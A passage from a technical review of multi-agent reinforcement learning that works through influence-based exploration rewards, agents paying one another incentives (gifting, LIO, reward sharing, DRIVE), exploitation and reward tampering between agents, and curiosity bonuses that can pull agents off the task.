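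$$\log \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}$$

multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The numerator is the probability of agent 2's next state, $s_2'$, given what both agents are doing. The denominator is the probability of the same next state given only what agent 2 is doing, averaged over whatever agent 1 tends to do.

Suppose in the door task, agent 2 is at the door and tries to walk through. Agent 1 is rarely on the switch that keeps it open, so on average agent 2 succeeds with probability 0.1. When agent 1 is on the switch, the probability is 0.9. In that case, agent 1's reward is $\log(0.9/0.1) = \log 9 \approx 2.2$ if agent 2 gets through and $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$ if it fails. Agent 1's average reward while on the switch is about 1.8.

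Agent 2 would have tried the door either way, so the reward for influencing actions would be zero at this step. EITI also doesn't require agent 2 to notice who opened the door.

### Influence on value

EITI gives the same reward for letting a teammate into an empty cupboard as for letting it into the room that contains the goal. The second method, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), takes the value of the new state into account. Agent 1's extra reward is

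$$\beta\left[\,u_2 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}\right) V_2(s')\right]$$

where $u_2$ is agent 2's current novelty bonus and $V_2(s')$ is the total reward, including novelty, that agent 2 can expect from the new state onwards. At the door, the factor in round brackets is $1 - 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.89$. If agent 2 can expect a further 10 beyond the door, the second term is about 8.9 with $\gamma$ close to 1. If nothing of value is there, it is 0, while EITI still gives 2.2.

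EDTI filters out useless doors over the course of training. At first, every closed room is new, so every door has some value. The novelty wears off as the agents explore, until only doors that lead to the task reward still have value.

The same calculation can test whether the methods reward obstruction. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and agent 2 gets through a door half the time on average. Agent 2's expected value is 10 on the far side and 0 on the near side. The table gives agent 1's average influence reward, leaving out $\beta$ and $u_2$.

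| What agent 1 does | Agent 2's chance of getting through | EITI | EDTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.9 | 0.37 | 4 |
| Makes no difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets in the way | 0.1 | 0.37 | −4 |

EITI has the same problem as the reward for influencing actions. EDTI penalises the obstruction, but only through the occasions when agent 2 gets through despite it, because the bracketed factor is then $1 - 0.5/0.1 = -4$. If agent 1 blocks the door completely, there are no such occasions, so its average reward is 0 instead of the −5 that the change in agent 2's prospects would imply. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agents also share the task reward, so blocking a teammate would usually reduce the blocker's own task reward too. Agents with separate rewards don't have this protection.

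### Doors, a box and a beast

Wang and colleagues tested both methods with five seeds per task.

Pass is the door task, with a team reward of 1,000 once both agents have reached the far room. EITI and EDTI solved it much faster than the three other methods that succeeded, one of which was Iqbal and Sha's. The reward for influencing actions, combined with a novelty bonus, did not solve it. EITI's reward highlighted the switches and the door within 100 training updates, while EDTI's took about 2,100 because its agents first had to learn what was valuable. Rewarding each agent with its partner's full expected value also failed, because most of that value did not depend on the agent's own actions.

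Secret-room has three rooms on the right, and only one of them leads to a reward. A switch on the left opens all three doors, and each room on the right has a switch for its own door. Only two of these six switch-door pairs matter. After 7,400 updates, EITI still treated the three doors alike, while EDTI's reward had concentrated on the two useful pairs. EDTI also learned the task better than EITI.

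Push-box is the heavy-box task that Liu and colleagues also used. A single agent can't move the box, so any movement is a sign that the agents are affecting each other. Both influence-based methods did considerably better than the others, which earned little or no reward. But they are not fast, since influence-based methods still scored zero after 3 million steps in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

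In **Island**, agents can settle for small rewards and miss a larger one. Two agents can collect nine treasures worth 10 each, which they do best by spreading out. They can also catch a beast worth 300, but it has 8 units of energy to each agent's 5 and will beat an agent that fights alone. EITI and EDTI learned to hunt the beast sooner than the other methods because, when both agents are near it, each affects how fast the other loses health. EITI and EDTI also outperformed the other methods in a larger version with four agents.

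EITI did better in tasks where every way of affecting a teammate led towards the reward, and EDTI did better in the other tasks. Both methods need estimates of the transition probabilities. In the Pass task, estimating them by counting required a table of 100 million entries per agent. A small neural network could replace the table, but the agents then learned slightly more slowly.

### Influence on what others discover

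EITI and EDTI need every agent's state and action during training. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* introduces MACE, in which each agent sends the others only one novelty number per step. Every agent gets the sum of all these numbers as a bonus. If agent 1 is somewhere familiar with novelty 0.1 and agent 2 has just found something with novelty 0.9, both get 1.0.

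The sum rewards agent 1 for agent 2's discovery even if agent 1 had nothing to do with it. MACE therefore adds a second reward, which the system computes at the end of the episode:

$$z_j \log \frac{p(a_i \mid o_i, z_j)}{\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the discounted total of the novelty that agent $j$ finds from that step on. The denominator is how often agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ when it observes $o_i$. The numerator is the same frequency, counting only the cases where agent $j$ went on to find that much novelty.

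Suppose agent 1, when near the switch, steps towards it 25% of the time. In the cases where agent 2 then found a total novelty of 6, agent 1 had stepped towards the switch 75% of the time. The reward for that step is $6 \ln(0.75/0.25) = 6 \ln 3 \approx 6.6$. If agent 1's action were unrelated to agent 2's discovery, the two probabilities would be equal and the reward would be 0.

The factor $z_j$ in front turns ordinary mutual information into weighted mutual information. The MACE paper shows why this matters by comparing two situations. In the first, agent 1's choice mostly decides whether the other agent gets 1 or 5, and in the second, whether it gets 5 or 9. If agent 1 takes its two actions equally often, the mutual information is 0.31 in both situations, but the weighted version is 0.93 in the first and 2.17 in the second. The weight also reduces the reward for obstruction. An action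 that is three times as common before a poor outcome, with a total novelty of 0.5, gives a reward of only $0.5 \ln 3 \approx 0.55$.

Unlike the counterfactual methods, MACE only measures which actions tend to come before discoveries. If agent 1 often turns left at about the time agent 2 reaches a new room, MACE could reward agent 1 for a coincidence.

The main tests compared MACE with versions that lacked one or both of its parts, using five to eight runs per task. Three of the tasks were grid mazes with switches and doors, including one where three agents had to open doors in a particular order. Agents that used only their own novelty solved none of these mazes. Summing the agents' novelties improved results, and adding the second reward improved them further. That reward was highest around the switch, and replacing it with either unweighted mutual information or $z_j$ alone gave worse results.

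MACE also did best in three versions of a cooking game in which two agents, separated by a counter, have to pass each other ingredients and dishes. There the summed novelty contributed more than the influence reward. In three StarCraft battles, MACE learned faster or won more often than its reduced versions, but the weight on the influence reward had to be set for each battle and ranged from 0.005 to 1. Liu and colleagues' method needed fewer samples than MACE in two of the mazes, but it had the advantage of seeing the full state. MACE's messages are tiny, but every agent has to be able to reach every other one throughout training.

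### Focusing influence on what rarely changes

A team can have plenty of influence and still get nowhere if its members keep pushing different things. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for jointly changing the same parts of the environment. Their method, FIM, treats the state as a list of variables, such as the coordinates of a box. A learned model predicts how much each variable $d$ will change, and the influence on it is

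$$\text{Inf}^d = \sum_i \Bigl(\text{change in } d - \text{average change in } d \text{ if agent } i \text{ acted at random}\Bigr)$$

In one task, a box moves one cell if one agent pushes it and two cells if both do. If a random action pushes the box one time in eight, then when both agents push, replacing either one with a random agent would reduce the average movement from 2 to 1.125 cells. The total influence is therefore $0.875 + 0.875 = 1.75$, compared with 0.75 when only one agent pushes.

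FIM also keeps a running total for each variable, $e^d$, which adds each new influence and slowly decays. The reward is

$$\sum_d w_d \,\text{Inf}^d_t \,\max(e^d_{t-1}, 1)$$

After two joint pushes on the same box, the running total is about 3.5. A third push on that box gives $1.75 \times 3.5 \approx 6.1$ before weighting, while a joint push on a different box gives only 1.75. This difference encourages the agents to keep pushing the same box.

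The weights $w_d$ are larger for variables whose changes have low entropy under the current policy, meaning that they hardly vary. With the setting Park and colleagues used, an entropy lower by 0.5 makes the weight about 150 times larger. A box that no agent has managed to move therefore gets much more weight than an agent's own position, which changes all the time.

In the task with two boxes, only the full version of FIM succeeded. Removing either the weights or the running totals made it fail, and QMIX and three other exploration methods, including FoX, also failed. FIM also had the highest success rates on eight StarCraft maps with a reward only for the final result, and in eight football scenarios. Park and colleagues tuned FIM's settings but ran the other methods with their developers' code, which probably widened FIM's lead.

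In StarCraft, the weights ended up concentrated on the enemies' health, and the agents learned to focus their fire on one enemy at a time. In football, the weights ended up concentrated on the goalkeeper, who normally stays put, and the attackers learned to draw the keeper out of position and then score.

Displacing a goalkeeper is within the rules, but FIM selected the keeper because it rarely moved, not because displacing it was allowed or useful. In a warehouse, the same rule could give a high weight to a safety gate that is always closed. The formula also uses the absolute size of a change, so it rewards changes in either direction. In StarCraft, agents that avoided fighting kept their health steady, so the weight on their own health rose. Park and colleagues report that this encouraged the agents to fight. It helped them win, but it also means they got an intrinsic reward for being hurt.

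### Control over one's own future

An agent can also harm others without any reward for influencing them. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, study agents that seek control over their own future. An agent's empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between its next actions and the state it will later observe:

$$\mathcal{E}(x_0) = \max_{\pi}\, I(Y_t;\, U_{0:t-1} \mid X_0 = x_0)$$

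$U_{0:t-1}$ is the sequence of actions, $Y_t$ is the part of the future state relevant to the agent, and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions from the current state $x_0$. Empowerment is high when different actions lead to clearly different futures and low when most actions have the same result, as for an agent stuck in a corner.

With several agents, each treats the others' actions as noise that blurs its own effect. Shah and colleagues approximate the dynamics as linear and the noise as Gaussian. For a single variable, the calculation then reduces to

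$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{S}{N + I}\right)$$

where $S$ is the strength of the agent's own effect, $N$ is sensor noise and $I$ is interference from others. With $S = 8$ and $N = 1$, empowerment is 1.10 if there is no interference and 0.55 if $I = 3$. The agents take turns adjusting how they would spread their effort over possible actions until none can improve its own empowerment. Each then moves towards states where its empowerment is higher. They have no task reward and don't learn from experience, since the method computes their actions from a known model of the environment.

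In the first experiment, two agents each controlled a pendulum, and an elastic tendon connected the pendulums' tips. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, using the tendon to constrain the weaker agent. Agents of similar strength could both get their pendulums upright, but each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. So an agent can have a reason to constrain another even if it is indifferent to what the other does.

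When Shah and colleagues had the right-hand agent maximise its partner's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum got upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone. They also simulated flocks in which each agent tends to align with its neighbours. When 125 agents each maximised their own empowerment, they split into two opposing streams instead of settling on one direction. Maximising another agent's empowerment doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits, though. When 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximised a single leader's empowerment, the leader moved against the flock while the others lined up with one another and lost much of their own freedom to turn.

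## Rewards that agents give one another

In the influence methods above, a fixed formula sets an agent's reward for affecting its teammates. Agents can also reward each other. In the door task, an agent trying to reach the far room could reward its partner for standing on the switch. The partner then has a reason to try the switch, even if it gains nothing from reaching the room. These rewards, called incentives, matter most when agents have separate rewards, because a shared team reward already gives every agent a reason to help.

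### Gifting as an ordinary action

The simplest method adds a "give" action to the ones an agent already has. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with ten agents in Harvest, the game where apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many. A gift is worth 1, split equally among the agents within range. They compared three ways of funding it:

- Zero-sum: the giver loses 1 for every gift, so the total reward stays the same.
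- Fixed budget: each agent can give away 40 per episode and can't spend it on itself.
- Replenishable budget: the budget starts at zero and grows by 1 for every two apples the agent collects.

When agents give rewards from a fixed budget, the gift does not reduce the giver's own reward, and the recipient gains reward that did not come from collecting apples. Ten agents can create up to 400 units of reward per episode this way, which could draw them away from the task.

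Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. Between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, agents with gift budgets and agents that couldn't give gifts picked the apples too fast, and their returns collapsed. The returns of agents with zero-sum gifts barely fell, and these agents reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

Generosity explains only part of this. The agents explored with ε-greedy, so early in training they often gave at random and lost reward whenever another agent was in range. They could avoid the loss by removing that agent with the beam. Lupu and Precup believe agents therefore learned early to aim the beam and later used it to limit the number of pickers. With both beams switched off, zero-sum agents still became greedy more slowly than the others, so the gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. But gifting nearly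 stopped in all three versions, because each agent does best by accepting gifts and giving none.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested gifting, in which agents give one another rewards, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks. Over 15 seeds, the agents soon stopped using zero-sum gifting and both defected. Budgeted gifting produced only brief periods of cooperation.

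Gifting is hard to learn because the benefit comes too late. If agent 1 gives reward to agent 2 for pulling a lever, agent 1 loses reward at once. Agent 2's behaviour changes only when its policy next updates, and it may need many updates before it pulls the lever often. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards within one episode, so agent 1 learns from the reward it lost but not from any reward it later gains because agent 2 pulls the lever more often.

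Agents can struggle to learn to give even when the giver loses nothing. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) gave two agents one key. Each agent earned a small reward for opening its own door, and both earned a larger one if both doors opened. To get the larger reward, the first agent had to drop the key after using it, but the second couldn't tell that the first had dropped it. In ten runs per algorithm, agents trained with every algorithm tested, including QMIX and MAVEN, opened both doors less often than random agents did. Plain policy-gradient agents did much better than random once they could see their own last action.

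### Learning through the recipient's update

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which an agent that gives rewards takes the recipient's learning into account. The paper illustrates LIO with a game called the Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent receives a reward of −1 for pulling the lever or for walking to the door while it is closed. The best joint return is therefore $10 - 1 = 9$.

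Without a reward from its partner, an agent earns −1 for pulling the lever and 0 for staying put. If the partner gives it $p$ for pulling, it earns $p - 1$, so pulling is worthwhile when $p$ is above 1. When $p$ is 1.5, the agent at the lever ends up with 0.5, and the agent that leaves ends up with 8.5.

Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a payment to each of them. In the Escape Room, payments range from 0 to 2. Training repeats these steps:

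1. The agents play an episode. At each step, agent $j$ receives its extrinsic reward plus the payments from all the others, where $\eta^i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function:

$$r^j = r^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i \ne j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i, a^{-i})$$

2. Each recipient updates its policy parameters $\theta^j$ with an ordinary policy gradient. $G^j_t$ is its return from step $t$ on, including payments, and $\beta$ is the learning rate:

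$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)\, G^j_t$$

3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts $\eta^i$ to increase its own extrinsic return in the new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first one:

$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\Bigr] - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \lVert r_{\eta^i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t) \rVert_1$$

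The double bars add up the payments to all recipients, and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. The payments affect the first term only by changing what the recipients learned in step 2, so the giver applies the chain rule through that update:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\Bigr] = \sum_{j \ne i} \bigl(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j\bigr)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\Bigr]$$

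The first factor is how a slightly different reward from the giver would have changed the recipient's update. The second is how that change would affect the giver's return. If a larger reward from agent 1 makes agent 2 pull the lever more often, which lets agent 1 leave more often, the gradient increases that reward.

The method is sensitive to the cost weight $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is too high, incentives fall to zero before agents learn their effect, and if it is zero, agents may keep giving useless incentives. The basic method also needs access to the other agents' policy parameters. A decentralised version estimates each partner's policy from its behaviour and simulates the policy update, but it still needs the partner's observations and rewards.

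### Results with LIO

Over 20 runs of the **Escape Room**, LIO agents came close to the best joint return, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three players, two of whom must pull the lever. Ordinary policy-gradient agents either stayed put or walked to the closed door. Adding a "give" action to these agents sometimes worked, but results varied widely between runs. The same was true when Yang and colleagues added this action to LOLA, a method that chooses actions to steer how an opponent learns. The decentralised version of LIO solved both games, but more slowly.

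In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Let $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ be the payments for cooperating and defecting. In a one-step version of the game, Yang and colleagues show that the recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$$

Each giver's update raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$, so the expression eventually becomes positive and both agents learn to cooperate. In 20 runs of the repeated game, pairs of LIO agents ended with a joint return near −2, the value for cooperation. But the proof leaves out the cost of giving rewards, and that cost was zero in the experiment, so neither shows that agents would keep giving rewards when the cost applies.

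In **Cleanup**, over five runs on each of two small maps, one of two LIO agents learned to clean the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned more than inequity-averse agents or ordinary learners with a "give" action, and nearly as much as a centralised learner trained on their joint reward. The penalty for giving rewards was again very small. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, giving a reward of 2 counted as a penalty of 0.0002. The Escape Room results are better evidence that LIO can work when giving is penalised, because $\alpha$ was 1 there.

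### Why recipients have to keep exploring

An agent that never pulls the lever never receives the reward for it, so it can't learn that the reward exists. The agent offering the reward gets no useful feedback either.

A simplified Escape Room shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose the recipient pulls the lever with probability $p$ and otherwise stays put, while the giver always walks to the door and gets 10 or −1. The recipient learns by adjusting the log-odds of pulling. For a small policy update, the giver's gain from raising the payment is then about $11\beta\,p^2(1-p)^2$ per unit of payment, while its cost rises by $\alpha p$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$:

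| Probability of pulling | Gain from paying more | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

When the recipient rarely pulls the lever, the giver does better by reducing the payment, just when a larger one is needed.

Yang and colleagues therefore make every agent take a random action at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. In the two-player Escape Room, $\varepsilon$ fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Agents had three actions to choose from, so each still chose the lever at least 3.3% of the time. With three players, $\varepsilon$ fell only to 0.3, so each agent chose the lever at least 10% of the time.

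In Cleanup, the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ fell to 0.05, and the incentives became less accurate. Yang and colleagues tested the apple-collecting agent with scripted partners during training. Up to episode 35,000, it rewarded successful cleaning more than firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and so gave it no more examples to learn from. But exploration can also lead agents to try actions that are wrongly rewarded, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason why one agent temporarily stopped cleaning near episode 30,000.

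### Paying peers for exploration

Lupu and Precup suggest that an agent could reward others for visiting states that it is uncertain about or suspects may be unsafe. In the second case, the danger would move from the agent giving the reward to the one receiving it.

Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, reward agents for influencing what their peers discover. Their agents send each other messages, and agent $j$ receives

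$$r_j = \sum_{k \ne j} \bigl[\alpha\, PI_{j\to k} + \beta\, PI_{j\to k}\, r_k + \gamma\, VI_{j\to k}\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. $PI_{j\to k}$ measures how much $j$'s message changed $k$'s choice of action, as in the social influence reward. $VI_{j\to k}$ measures how much the message changed the return that $k$ expects. The middle term is new and gives $j$ a share of $k$'s reward $r_k$, which can include $k$'s novelty bonus.

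Suppose $k$ would explore with probability 0.3 without the message and 0.6 with it. If $k$ explores and earns a novelty bonus of 0.5, $j$ gets $\ln(0.6/0.3) \times 0.5 \approx 0.35$, with $\beta = 1$. If $k$ instead earns the same bonus from an action that the message made half as likely, $j$ loses 0.35. Unlike LIO's incentives, these rewards follow a fixed formula and don't reduce $k$'s own reward.

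Kölle and colleagues tested this on a task with four agents that each produce items. An agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, or explore, which gives no immediate reward. After 2,000 successful attempts to explore, every agent's production rises. An attempt is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at the same time.

Each version was trained with three seeds and evaluated over 600 episodes. Agents with no bonus got worse during training, while a novelty bonus from random network distillation improved results. Adding any one of the three terms to that bonus improved them further. The middle term gave the highest return and the least variation. With it, two agents did more of the exploring and the other two mostly consumed.

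But the agents trained with the first term explored the most, although they got no share of their peers' novelty. Sharing novelty therefore seems to have helped the team's return without being the main cause of exploration. Kölle and colleagues didn't test agents that could send messages but got no reward for influence, so some of the gain may come from the messages themselves.

### How much agents need to share

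Agents can also agree in advance to share a fixed part of everything they earn, so they don't need to decide on a payment for every action. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much of its reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. If each of $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ and divides the rest equally among the others, agent $i$ ends up with

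$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns an agent 1 and cooperating gives its partner 3. If each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to its partner, defecting is worth $s$ to the agent and cooperating is worth $3(1-s)$. Cooperating is better if $s < 3/4$, so each agent has to give away more than a quarter of its reward.

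The same calculation works for the Escape Room. If both agents keep 90% of their own reward, the one at the lever gets $-0.9 + 1 = 0.1$, which is better than staying put, and the other gets 8.9. Sharing rewards this way doesn't determine who pulls the lever, and both agents would rather be the one that leaves.

Who receives the shared reward also matters. In one three-player game, each player's cooperation gives a reward of 3 to one other player. With equal sharing, players can keep at most 3/5 of their own reward and still have reason to cooperate. This rises to 3/4 if each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it. Willis and colleagues use a linear program to find the arrangement that transfers the least reward. The method requires binding agreements and a reward that all players value equally.

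In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the threshold for longer games by training seven agents with five seeds. They started with selfish agents and gradually increased the share of rewards that agents gave away. In Commons Harvest, a version of the apple-picking game, the group collected 295 on average when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. In Clean Up, a version of the river game, the threshold was between 25% and 29%. Agents therefore had to give away about 70% or more of their rewards.

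These thresholds depend partly on the agents' training. Agents that had not first learned to be selfish in a group could cooperate while keeping slightly more of their own rewards. Even after sharing solved overharvesting, seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less than a single agent had collected alone.

### Exploitation and tampering

An LIO agent rewards other agents to benefit itself. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself. The two agents' joint return was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation.

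An ordinary learner facing a defector gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so an extra reward just above 1 for cooperating is enough to change its choice. If the extra reward is 1.1, the learner ends up with −1.9, which is slightly better than the −2 from mutual defection but much worse than the −1 it would get if both cooperated.

A recipient can even end up worse off than if it had ignored the rewards other agents gave it. In another version of the Escape Room, only one agent could leave, and the other, the recipient, could only pull the lever or stay put. The recipient's average return was below the 0 it would have earned by staying put. It had learned to pull the lever early in training, when it was still exploring. Later, the rewards didn't always make up for the penalty for pulling the lever, but by then the recipient explored too little to switch back. Continued exploration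 therefore also helps protect recipients by letting them discover that an action is no longer worthwhile.

Agents can exploit others without giving them rewards. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents learned to exploit opponents that were also learning. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents could exploit opponents that began by defecting only after a longer period of cooperation.

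LIO recipients also can't refuse an incentive. Every incentive is added directly to the reward they learn from, so a sender can tamper with that reward. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with simulated robots, using ten runs per environment. The attacker sent every other agent the same large incentive regardless of what that agent did, and the success rate in the Escape Room dropped sharply.

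Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the reward given to the recipients outweighs all their other rewards, so they stop learning and exploring. A constant reward doesn't change which action is best at a given step, but it can make the difference between actions hard to detect. In the Escape Room, it can also encourage delay, because the episode ends when someone leaves. If an agent receives 100 per step in a five-step episode, it gets 400 less if the episode ends after one step.

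Ignoring payments can also be selfish. In another test, one agent ignored the payments it received but still paid the others, and consistently got the highest possible reward. Training on the two-player game took 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, possibly because it was clear from the start which agent would leave.

### Proposed remedies

Yang and colleagues suggest that recipients could accept or reject incentives according to how the sender behaves, but they didn't test this. A recipient could also cap the incentives it accepts. This would limit tampering, but the right cap depends on the size of the task rewards. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma were ten times larger, cooperation would require an incentive above 10, but LIO capped incentives at 3 in that game.

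Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO cooperated with the original payoffs but did much worse after they rescaled them. Their own method, DRIVE, bases payments on differences between agents' rewards:

1. An agent whose latest result is at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own average reward so far in the episode and sends back the difference.
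3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. With several neighbours, each agent uses the lowest difference.

Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting and gets 0, while agent 2 keeps cooperating and gets −3. If only agent 1 sends its reward, the difference is $-3 - 0 = -3$. Agent 1 ends up with −3 and agent 2 with 0, so defecting no longer benefits agent 1. This stays true if all the rewards are multiplied by ten. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE favours cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that agents will always learn to cooperate. DRIVE also relies on honest reports, since a defector could avoid the penalty by never sending its reward.

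In an older method, agents exchange fixed tokens instead. An agent that is doing well sends its neighbour a positive token, and the neighbour replies with a positive token if it is also doing well and a negative one if not. In the quantum-circuit experiment where gifting failed, Kölle and colleagues found that a version of this method reached more than 87% mutual cooperation. The tokens were worth 1. Altmann and colleagues calculate that this is the minimum for the standard payoffs they use, so larger payoffs would require larger tokens.

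Agents can also choose how much reward to share with each partner. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent bases this amount on its relationship with the partner, so it can share less with one that exploits it.

Even without exploitation, the same agent may always get the job that lowers its own reward. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) studied agents whose objectives include each other's outcomes, instead of agents that give one another rewards. Each agent estimates how others are doing from what it would have earned in their place. The most productive settings often left one agent with almost no reward, so they gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns across episodes. The ledger reduces the value of further gains for an agent that has been ahead. With it, agents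 in the Escape Room shared the work of pulling the lever.

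## When the bonus works against the task

A bonus that an agent computes for itself can leave it worse off, as can rewards from a partner. The learning algorithm maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, and the policy with the highest total may do the task badly or not at all.

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent needs all 20 to walk down a familiar corridor to a goal worth 1. In the other direction are unexplored rooms, where the bonus averages 0.5 per step before it is multiplied by its weight $\beta$. Walking to the goal returns 1, and exploring returns $20 \times 0.5\beta = 10\beta$. The best policy is therefore to finish the task when $\beta = 0.05$, but to always explore instead when $\beta = 0.2$.

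With lifetime visit counts, the problem fades as the rooms become familiar. With an episodic bonus, it comes back in every episode.

In a team, one agent's exploration also changes what its teammates learn. In the door task, holding the switch was worth 8 once the partner did its half 80% of the time. If the partner starts spending half its episodes exploring elsewhere, holding the switch is worth only 4. An agent that can earn 5 on its own then learns to leave the switch, and its partner finds the door closed when it comes back. Son and colleagues say coordination can collapse when a teammate's exploration temporarily lowers the reward and the others respond as if their own behaviour had failed.

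### Curiosity with two kinds of learner

In *Curiosity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer (2019) added bonuses to independent Q-learning and to MADDPG, a policy-gradient method with centralised critics. The bonuses were visit counts over hashed observations, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation. Agents moved around a plane in four tasks, two cooperative and two competitive. Each combination ran with three seeds.

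The bonuses made little difference to independent Q-learning on the original tasks, which give informative rewards at every step, and slightly lowered MADDPG's performance on three of them. On the fourth, a chase, two of the bonuses made MADDPG's results look more stable, apparently only because the chasers never learned to catch their prey. Restricting what agents could see made results more variable, and the bonuses didn't help with that.

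The bonuses did help MADDPG when agents received a reward only every 25 steps. Its agents stood still or moved aimlessly without a bonus, but with one they learned useful behaviour on most tasks, though not as well as agents with frequent rewards. The count-based bonus worked best, probably because it decayed fastest. The bonuses again had little effect on independent Q-learning.

These rewards were "sparse" in a weaker sense than in Montezuma's Revenge. Episodes lasted 25 steps, and the reward was the average of what the agents would otherwise have received along the way, so even unskilled agents got some feedback in every full episode. The gain therefore doesn't show that curiosity helped agents find a reward they would otherwise have missed. All the experiments gave the bonus a weight of 5. A smaller weight might have done less harm on the original tasks.

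### Reducing the bonus over time

The simplest remedy is to reduce $\beta$ during training, so that the agents end up learning from the task reward alone. Schäfer proposes, without testing it, dividing each bonus by the largest one so far and by the elapsed time:

$$\bar r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{r^{\text{int}}_t}{t \cdot C \cdot \max_{t' \le t} r^{\text{int}}_{t'}}$$

With $C = 0.001$, a bonus that equals the largest so far is scaled to 1 at step 1,000 and to 0.01 at step 100,000. Dividing by the maximum means the designer doesn't need to know the bonus's natural scale. But the designer still has to choose $C$, and the bonus shrinks on the same schedule whatever the team has found. If the agents need 200,000 steps to get through the first door, they have almost no bonus left for exploring what is behind it.

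### Separate exploring and acting policies

The bonus can also go to a policy that the team won't use after training, as in Liu and colleagues' CMAE. *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson, 2019) gives the bonus to a single central agent that controls the whole team.

The bonus is an uncertainty estimate computed from the last-layer features of a neural network. With a small table of states, it would be proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the visit count. With a neural network, it is unreliable because the features keep changing during training, which makes old estimates out of date. It is also unclear which agent caused a surprising outcome, so every agent receives the largest estimate that any of them produces.

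The method is called independent centrally-assisted Q-learning (ICQL):

1. At the start of each episode, a coin toss decides whether the central agent or the ordinary, decentralised agents will act.
2. All experience goes into one shared store, whoever was in control.
3. The central agent learns from task reward plus bonus, and it can use the full state.
4. The decentralised agents learn from the same experience, but only from the task reward and their own observations.
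5. After training, the system discards the central agent.

The decentralised agents have to act in some training episodes. If they learned only from the central agent's episodes, a single decision that differed from the central agent's could later take them into situations for which they had no data.

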